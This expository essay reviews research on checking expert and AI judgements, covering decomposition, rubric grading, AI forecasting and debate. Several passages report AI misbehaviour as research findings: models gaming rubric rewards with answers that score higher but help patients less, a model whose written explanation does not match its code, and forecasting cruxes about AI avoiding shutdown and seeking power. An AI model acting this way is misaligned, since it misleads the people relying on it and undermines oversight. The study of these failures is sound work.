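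A formula must be accurate to justify a decision, but it doesn't have to resemble anyone's reasoning. In the common types of chick, the shape of the bump is so reliable that pointing to it is nearly enough to establish a single bird's sex. A sum of grades and test scores leaves most of the uncertainty about how a single student will do.

Sometimes a simple rule leads to a decision that people can defend without relying on the rule. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected that these would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and got three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion should count, so the researchers counted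 them equally. The bullet with the highest score was better than the one already in use on all three criteria, and everyone involved accepted it. They had to trust the experts' ratings to see that it was an improvement, but not the equal weights, because it would have scored higher than the old bullet under any weights.

For the flood barrier, a formula could help most with narrow questions that have come up many times, such as how much a certain kind of clay settles. Kahneman and Klein say a formula needs, among other things, a set of similar past cases, an outcome that can be measured reliably, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. The question about clay may meet all of these requirements if the city has good records from old building sites, but the decision to build the barrier doesn't meet them.

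### When describing something makes people worse at it

Asking an expert for reasons may also damage the judgement. In an experiment published in 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to identify him in a line-up. The researchers called this *verbal overshadowing*.

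In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in many laboratories, and ran two versions because of a timing mistake. In the original experiment, people described the robber 20 minutes after the video and saw the line-up straight afterwards. In the first replication, they described him straight after the video and then waited 20 minutes before seeing the line-up. Schooler (2014) admits that he checked the plan and missed the difference. Describing the robber lowered identification by only 4 percentage points across the 31 replications with the wrong timing, but by 16 points with the original timing.

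The effect is therefore real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends on details of the procedure. Nobody can tell from these results which of the two intervals matters, because both changed at once. In the original study, people who had described the robber more often picked the wrong man and more often said that the robber wasn't there. In the replications, the only increase was in people saying that he wasn't there.

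One possible explanation is that describing a face makes people concentrate on separate features, and that they are still doing so when they look at the line-up. If so, an expert who has to justify each part of a judgement could lose some of the ability to judge the whole. Experts can probably avoid much of this loss by recording their verdict before they explain it. Someone who only reads the description may still learn something useful, because the loss affects the person who gives it.

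Training seems to matter too. In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) expected that describing something would make it harder to recognise when people can perceive more than they have words for. They tested people who didn't drink wine, untrained regular drinkers, and trained experts. The regular drinkers became worse at recognising a wine after describing it, but the experts didn't. On this evidence, an engineer who has spent years writing reports about soil should be at less risk of this than one who has only worked on sites.

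Experts can have words for what they perceive without their skill depending on those words. *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* compared 24 wine experts with 24 novices. The experts remembered the smell of wines better and described smells more accurately and consistently. But the experts' ability to name smells was unrelated to their ability to remember them. A judge would therefore be wrong to take an eloquent description as a sign of a good memory for smells, and an engineer's well-written report may likewise be no sign of skill.

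### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often excellent. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and mostly agreed. In their view, people develop intuitive skill when two conditions hold:

1. **The environment is regular enough.** There are stable relationships between cues that someone could identify and what happens next.
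2. **The person has had a chance to learn them.** This takes long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Without both, experience may produce confidence without skill. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate. He and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign that an intuition is right.

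Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he examined them by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Kahneman and Klein cite a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of occupations in which researchers have found real expertise. It includes test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and soil judges. Another list, of occupations in which experienced people perform poorly, includes stockbrokers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and bad at spotting fraud.

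Whether to trust an expert's intuition therefore depends on the particular judgement, and few large decisions as a whole meet the conditions for trusting it. A fire commander who orders a crew out of a building because the floor feels wrong has seen many fires and soon learned how each one ended. A council that approves a harbour barrier does so once and waits decades to learn how well it works. Most decisions about wars and new technologies are like the council's. They include smaller judgements that people make often, and those may deserve more trust than the overall decision.

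The engineer's case is less clear. Soil judges are on the list of experts who perform well, but they can learn from a laboratory test the same week whether they identified a sample correctly. Ground can take years to settle, and an engineer may have moved to another city by then, so thirty years of foundation work could have included very little feedback. The council should ask how often the engineer went back to check the finished foundations.

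Kahneman and Klein's account also weakens the idea that good intuition can't be put into words. They accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation matches a pattern in memory. It must be possible in principle to specify the cues, even if the expert can't name them. Without such cues, nobody can have a skilled intuition.

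Even if chess masters could put all their intuition into words, the result would be far too long for a judge to check, since by one estimate they can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. To check a single move, however, a judge may need only the few patterns that bear on it. Weaker players can often see that a great player's idea is right once someone leads them through it, but they already know a lot of chess, and a judge may not.

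The regularity and quick feedback that allow an expert to learn also allow other people, including a judge, to test the expert by comparing predictions with outcomes. If nobody can explain or test an intuition, there is little reason to think it reflects skill. This applies to anyone's intuition about where the port will be in fifty years.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

An AI system can also have skills that it can't explain. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

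They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they recorded this activity along AlphaZero's preferred line of play (z⁺) and along a worse line (z⁻). They then looked for the simplest direction v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, meaning that the preferred line always has at least as much of the concept as the worse one. For concepts that describe something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

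Most directions found like this may be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each candidate concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further test removed 27.1% of the rest because they weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human games. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

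The learner at this stage was another program, so the 97.6% doesn't show that people could learn only 2.4% of what AlphaZero knows. The researchers attribute the rejections to their requirement that the learner disagree with the full version on at least four fifths of the positions. Some concepts may have been rejected simply because earlier versions already knew them.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. One went from solving 0 of 12 puzzles to 5 of 12. The others went from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The paper reports gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. Together, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move on 25% of puzzles before studying its solutions and 47% after. Scores improved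 on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

With so few players and puzzles, these numbers are only suggestive. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may partly have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think this is less likely for players who already look for such moves.

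Like trainee chick sexers, the grandmasters saw only examples of the concepts, never descriptions. The researchers tried to describe one concept to their readers as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position over the long term, but warned that their words might not capture it.

Individual moves were easier to explain. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where an enemy pawn can attack it, then retreats to the square the grandmaster had wanted to use. This apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward and weakens Black's king, so that a few moves later White can sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. Another strong player can follow this by playing through the moves.

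Nobody can state the general idea behind AlphaZero's moves very well, but people can say something definite about a single move. Dawes's formulas have almost the opposite problem, since anyone can state the rule but it provides little information about one applicant. AlphaZero's situation is better for a judge in a debate, who has to decide one case at a time. The judge must still be able to follow the moves, and Schut and colleagues chose some of the best players in the world because they thought anyone weaker might need a different kind of teaching.

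In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter chess program built as a transformer, the design behind most language models. Its early layers represented human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for the program's stronger play. If large language models develop in a similar way, explanations in familiar terms may be least accurate for their most capable reasoning.

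A language model can describe what it has learned, which AlphaZero can't, but the description may be wrong. Teaching people and then testing them on new cases avoids relying on the description, because the tests measure whether they have improved. An AI system could teach the city's engineers to recognise weak ground, using old sites where the outcome is known. The councillors would still have to trust the engineers' judgement of the samples, but they could look at the engineers' test scores first.

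## Does a judgement survive being split into parts?

With Dawes's formulas, people noticed the features of each case and used arithmetic to combine them. Debate and decomposition take this further, because the people who judge the parts may never see the whole. Researchers have tried splitting up judgements about film reviews, programs, quantities, intelligence reports and medical answers. The results were sometimes many times more accurate and sometimes worse.

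### Judging a film review from quotations

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested the factored cognition hypothesis on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An Ought employee read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The employee then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short supporting quotations. A second reader added quotations that counted against each step.

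The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw only one step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The researchers analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. After seeing the data, Ought chose a pass mark that would let few false claims through. When judges saw the full arguments, 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones passed, an accuracy of 69%. Under a stricter rule, which required the median judge to think each step at least 75% likely, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Arguments with subclaims also did not do clearly better than arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim.

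Ought examined the mistakes under another pass mark, which let through nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine, the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none showed that the politics was the reason for this excitement. The reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic take on history. The second reader couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing.

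Several true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread thinly. A review might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Someone who reads both paragraphs can tell that the film is avant-garde, but a few short quotations may not be enough to show it. Ought expected larger arguments to help but hadn't tested them. Mistakes by the people who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, so more careful work might have prevented some of them.

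### Ten minutes on someone else's program

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe an experiment that Goldhaber led in 2018 with input from Ought. Programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that needed both an idea and some code. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem.

The 103 volunteers worked for 48 hours in total on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans say that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The comparison is rough because the players were new to this way of working and the work was spread unevenly, with 15 problems never getting more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one player working alone.

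In the longest relay, 41 players spent a total of nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but they all missed a mistake in one line of code. Finding it would have required understanding both the problem and the program, which was too much to do in the ten minutes each player had.

One player later described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. For a problem about prime numbers, that task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do well without knowing what the test is for.

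EleutherAI, a research group, found that the early language model GPT-3 was much more accurate at arithmetic when it worked in several steps. Its accuracy rose from about 15% to 66% on the simplest expressions, and from under 2% to 17% on expressions nested three levels deep. Splitting the work up helped at every level, but every step had to be right, so most of the longer calculations still failed.

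### When to split an estimate

Few people know how many road accidents happen in the United States each year. They might get closer by estimating the number of drivers and the share who have an accident, then multiplying. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested this with 280 people and ten quantities. Some participants estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated parts chosen by the researchers, who then calculated the total.

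The table shows how far off the typical estimate was. A score of 1 is perfect, and 10 means ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Road accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
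| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the first six quantities, which are in the millions or billions, but worsened them for three of the four small ones. Only five of the ten differences are too large to put down to chance. Among those five, splitting helped with accidents, wheat, area and the coin, and hurt with the immigrants. In an earlier study, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon had similarly found that splitting helped most where people knew little about the answer.

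Errors in the parts multiply. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, but if one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. Splitting therefore works best when people know the parts better than the total and their errors don't all point the same way. For the number of Argentine immigrants, people disagreed as much about each part as about the total, so multiplying the parts made the estimates much worse. The calculation also relied on the US population, and people's typical guess at it was wrong by a factor of two, though in practice anyone can look that number up.

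MacGregor and Armstrong suggest asking several people to estimate both the whole and the parts. They advise against splitting a quantity if people's direct estimates of it agree more closely than the values calculated from their estimates of the parts. They also suggest splitting only quantities with at least seven digits, but this limit is fairly arbitrary, since the same distance has more digits in inches than in miles.

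Because the researchers chose the parts, these experiments don't show whether people can find a useful way to split a problem themselves.

### Intelligence reports, one item at a time

People can combine their estimates by multiplying them, but evidence about what a foreign government is planning comes with no such rule. The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) provides one. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed it to stop analysts from favouring their first idea. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis. They then add up only the ratings that count against each hypothesis, and pick the one with the least against it.

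This rule discards a lot of information. A hypothesis with ten items strongly in its favour and one against it loses to a hypothesis with nothing for or against it.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method on 50 British analysts, half of whom had just been trained in it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. The best answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46% if the traits are treated as independent.

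Of the analysts using ACH, 36% chose the Conda, compared with 33% of the others. Picking a tribe at random would have given 25%. In the ACH group, 20 of the 25 analysts took some account of which items of evidence were informative, compared with 8 of the 25 others. But only three of the ACH group used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the others, and ACH gives no instructions for using them. Nine of the ACH group also reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

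Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which Dhami and colleagues consider an improvement. The experiment therefore tests ACH as analysts use it. With 50 people, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The task was also unusually tidy, with exact percentages and no unreliable sources. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 people cases with vaguer evidence and informants of varying reliability. The cases had no single right answer, so they measured whether each person's probabilities were consistent with one another, and found that ACH gave no advantage.

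Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

Another way of splitting up evidence worked better. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) briefly taught 43 analysts to lay out a problem as a tree of numbers. For example, 300 of every 1,000 people might belong to one tribe, with 60 of them wearing a certain hat, and 450 to another, with 45 of them wearing it. Someone in that hat is then more likely to come from the first tribe, even though the second is bigger. The tree keeps the size of each tribe in the calculation, and the rules of probability determine how to combine the numbers.

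Before the lesson, 53% of the analysts always chose the option to which they had just given the higher probability, and afterwards 83% did. Practice may explain some of the gain, because the analysts took the second test straight after the lesson and Mandel compared their answers with their own earlier ones. The percentages also don't measure whether the analysts' choices were correct.

### Marking by checklist

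Medical schools have long had to decide whether examiners should tick off each thing a student does or rate the performance as a whole. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared the two methods on 144 performances. The examiners' overall ratings correlated at .85 with their ratings of nine broad competencies, but at only .19 with their scores on a checklist of specific tasks.

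Some of that gap may have little to do with splitting the judgement. An examiner's general impression of a student, if already formed, can influence all nine competency ratings. The checklist was also unreliable, and an unreliable score can't correlate strongly with anything. But the unreliability is surprising, since examiners adopted checklists to make marking more objective.

*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* concludes that growing evidence favours ratings of broad areas over checklists. One exception is *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, in which 45 physicians performed an ultrasound scan of the heart. Both kinds of score separated more skilled from less skilled physicians, but the checklist was more reliable. Its items used a five-point scale instead of a tick or a cross, and all the physicians scanned the same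 healthy person. A standard scan has a known list of views to get right, whereas in an emergency, what a doctor should do next depends on what has just happened.

### Rubrics as training targets

AI developers now use similar checklists, called rubrics, to train language models on questions that have no answer key. A second model, the grader, checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the training rewards answers that score well. The usual reward is a weighted sum,

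R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a medical question has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that meets that criterion and four others scores 0.5, while an answer that misses it but meets eight others scores 0.8.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on such sums can make a model's answers worse. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of health questions that each have their own criteria. Its score on those criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians, about whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

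The trained model wrote answers four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to make the advice to see a doctor easy to find. But cutting the answers by 42% left the second score unchanged, so length wasn't the main cause.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming one more specific item, without analyzing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

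Changing how the criteria were combined recovered some of the loss. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the model recovered a third of the loss. In a group of three, meeting one criterion then adds little unless the other two are likely to be met as well. Having the grader give a single score for the whole list recovered slightly more, nearly 40%. The researchers' own method, which rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels its credit, raised the second score to 36.8. The untrained model still scored well above that, although it met fewer of the detailed criteria. AI models did all the grading, so these scores don't show how physicians would rate the answers.

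The effect also depends on the subject. Two AI judges that saw the medical answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model, but they nearly always preferred the trained one for writing tasks.

Ought's experiment with film reviews had the opposite problem. It required every step to pass, so one badly chosen quotation could lead it to reject a true claim. Adding up scores makes a small mistake less damaging, but it also allows a high total despite a crucial omission. A council that scores a flood barrier out of 100 would have to decide in advance which failures no number of other points can make up for.

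Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a bad grader from a bad rubric. They had three stronger models check the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy according to the training grader. With a weak grader, all three rejected 39% of these new passes in medicine early in training and 65% later. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was passing an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

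A better grader didn't solve the second problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw only the answers preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because most criteria test whether something is present, and few penalise what shouldn't be there. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found a similar trade-off within rubrics, where the scores for some aspects of quality systematically fell as the total score rose.

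A checklist that works as a test may therefore stop working when it is used as a training target. The medical students may have known roughly what was on their checklist, but they hadn't practised against it thousands of times. Debaters in training would practise against the judge much as these models did against their graders.

### Explanations that don't help with checking

A judge can read the system's explanation and look for a mistake instead of scoring the answer piece by piece. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow such easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes.

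A 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* fits this argument. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with advice from an AI model. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for instance toward diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

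The explanations were images, so the result may not carry over to written arguments. But they show how an explanation can be relevant and still not help, since knowing which part of an X-ray influenced a model doesn't tell a clinician whether the patient has pneumonia. A written explanation could have the same weakness if it listed the factors behind a recommendation without giving the reader a way to test them.

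### Where to split the flood barrier decision

Splitting a judgement is most promising when people know the parts better than the whole, can judge each part separately, and have a sound rule for recombining them. The construction budget nearly meets these conditions. The council can ask several engineers to estimate the total cost and the costs of the gates, foundations and labour, then check whether their figures agree more closely on the total or on the parts. Adding up the parts is simple, but a wrong forecast of steel prices could push many of the estimates off in the same direction.

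The judgement about the ground on the east side may be harder to split. If the engineer's doubt comes from small signs spread across forty soil samples, people who each see only one sample could miss the pattern, just as short quotations failed to convey the avant-garde film. It would be safer for one expert to study all forty samples and state what they have in common, which others could check.

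The council also has to consider how the AI system learned to write its recommendation. If developers trained it on a published list of what councils look for, a high score on that list would mean little. The council could keep some of its criteria private, or ask an engineer who hasn't seen the list to read the whole plan and say whether it would work.

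## Can the reasons for a forecast be checked before the event?

On short questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome divided by the bots' probability for it. If the professionals gave the outcome 50%, a gap of 0.26 means the bots gave it about 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03, which is equivalent to 50% against about 41%.

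The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another set of questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells the services of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments), disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, the company says its work for clients hasn't shown AI systems to be as good, though it admits the sample is small. It also points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term, which limits the conclusions they can support.

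People can score a bot on its past forecasts without reading its reasons. If the city council wants to know how high the tide will be next month, it can ask the bot with the best record. It can't do that for the sea level in fifty years, so it has to decide whether the bot's reasons are good enough.

### Facts that anyone can look up

In 2019, forecasters in a tournament run for the US intelligence agencies predicted whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) quotes two of their reasons. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. A judge can quickly look up the second claim but has no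 obvious way to check the first.

The outcome is only weak evidence of which reason was better. North Korea test-fired a medium-range missile on 2 October, two days after the period ended. Someone who judged the two reasons by the result might have chosen the other one if the question had stayed open until the end of that week.

The facts in a rationale may not determine the forecast's probability, even when a judge can check all of them. Suppose the AI system gives a 15% chance that the city's port will move within thirty years, because 3 of 20 similar ports did. The council can look up all twenty. But if only six of them had run out of room to expand, as this port has, and all three that moved were among those six, the same method gives 50%. Both calculations are correct. The debaters can argue about which ports most resemble this one, but no record settles that question.

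Forecasters also have little time to explain themselves. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that nearly all tournaments have more than thirty questions, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. Few people can spend ten hours on each. A good forecaster could therefore probably write a fuller rationale than those found in tournaments if somebody paid for it.

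### What the writing gives away

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared writing by the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate users in its sample from a public forecasting site. The accurate users wrote more, expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often and referred more to the past. Models trained on these texts assigned users to the correct group about 70% of the time.

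The researchers also tried to identify good forecasters from the first justification each person wrote. Of the ten people one model ranked highest, eight were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast identified six out of ten. Among the top hundred, the difference was smaller, with 67 for the model and 62 for first-forecast accuracy.

Uncertain language is an ambiguous sign, though. Zong and colleagues also compared good and bad company earnings forecasts by each of 19 financial analysts, and found that the less accurate forecasts contained more uncertain statements. Careful people may hedge out of habit, but people may also hedge when the basis for a forecast is weak. A judge who sees only one rationale from a stranger can't tell which explains the hedging.

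A more recent study, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of this kind. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to score the rationales for 55,463 forecasts from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. It scored each rationale for sixty patterns, including using statistics, relying on gut feeling and looking only for evidence that fits a favoured answer. The researchers then combined the scores into one number and compared it with accuracy.

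The correlation between the text and accuracy was only .19 for a single forecast, but .51 for a forecaster's average over a season. The single-forecast figure is low partly because even an excellent forecast of 10% looks bad when the event happens. If both measures follow a bell curve, a judge using the season-long text would pick the better of two random forecasters about 67% of the time.

Across seasons, a track record predicted forecasters' results better than the text did. Their results in one season correlated at .70 with their results in the next, against .55 for the text. The .70 doesn't reflect accuracy alone, because this measure of results also rewards answering many questions, which some people probably do every season. For single forecasts, the text was slightly ahead, at .16 against .13.

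The text was much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Accuracy rose steeply across the lowest third of scores and then hardly changed. So a council could use a method like this to throw out weak rationales, but it would learn little about which of the rest to believe.

When people rated the same kind of rationale, their average ratings correlated at .07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with .23 for the model's scores on the same sample. People tended to rate longer rationales higher (their ratings correlated at .62 with the square root of the word count), although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy.

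This comparison is slightly unfair to the raters, who saw only the rationale. The model was also given the probability, and one of its most useful patterns was whether the two matched. In a second study with a different rating scale, people did slightly better than the model on single forecasts (.19 against .16), but still did worse at telling good forecasters from bad ones. They again preferred longer rationales, which is a worry for debate because a debater trained to persuade such judges may learn to write more.

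These scores measure habits that tend to go with accuracy, but none of them tests whether the reasons are true. A system that knows about the habits can imitate them. An AI system trained on such a score might mention base rates in every answer, much as the medical model learned to name more items without giving better advice. Karvetski and colleagues also warn that a rationale may not give the forecaster's real reasons.

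Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasons three AI systems gave for their forecasts, so anyone can read them before the outcome is known. But an AI system's written explanation may be unreliable. In one test in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026), a model working on computer code made correct claims in a fixed format while its fluent prose described unrelated algorithms. A programmer can notice this by reading the code, but someone reading a forecast for 2075 has no code to compare with the prose.

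### When neither side persuades the other

If people could check each other's reasons for forecasts about the distant future, arguing at length should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice on risks to humanity.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and later read what other teams had written. The organisers couldn't pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for the long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what others would answer. They also gave participants incentives to write persuasive explanations.

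Superforecasters and experts had hardly converged after months of debate and millions of words. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

In a second, smaller attempt, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The two groups spent eight weeks on a single question, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

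Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would narrow a gap of roughly twenty percentage points by about one.

This result counts against the idea that a dispute can always be narrowed to something a judge can look up. The two groups could name a fact that mattered to both of them, but it accounted for only about 5% of their disagreement. Part of the rest was about how quickly the world can change. The groups differed much more on this than on whether AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years, where the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Their beliefs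 about the speed of change seem to rest on an overall view of history rather than on any one claim.

This is limited evidence about debate. Nobody was trained to find the weakest point in the other side's case, as AI debaters would be, and there was no judge. Participants also had to persuade each other, which may be harder than persuading someone without a settled view.

Early results haven't settled who was right either. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-range questions. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July; superforecasters had given an average chance of 2.3% that this would happen by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. But over all the questions scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had no clear connection with how worried they were about AI, so the council couldn't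 use these scores to decide whom to believe about 2100.

Anyone can score a long-range forecast by waiting for the outcome. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. So expertise can help with long-range forecasts on some topics, but it may take decades to find out which ones.

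### How a list of stages changes the answer

A forecaster can make a large claim easier to dispute by splitting it into a series of smaller claims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated how likely each of six claims was to be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
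| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

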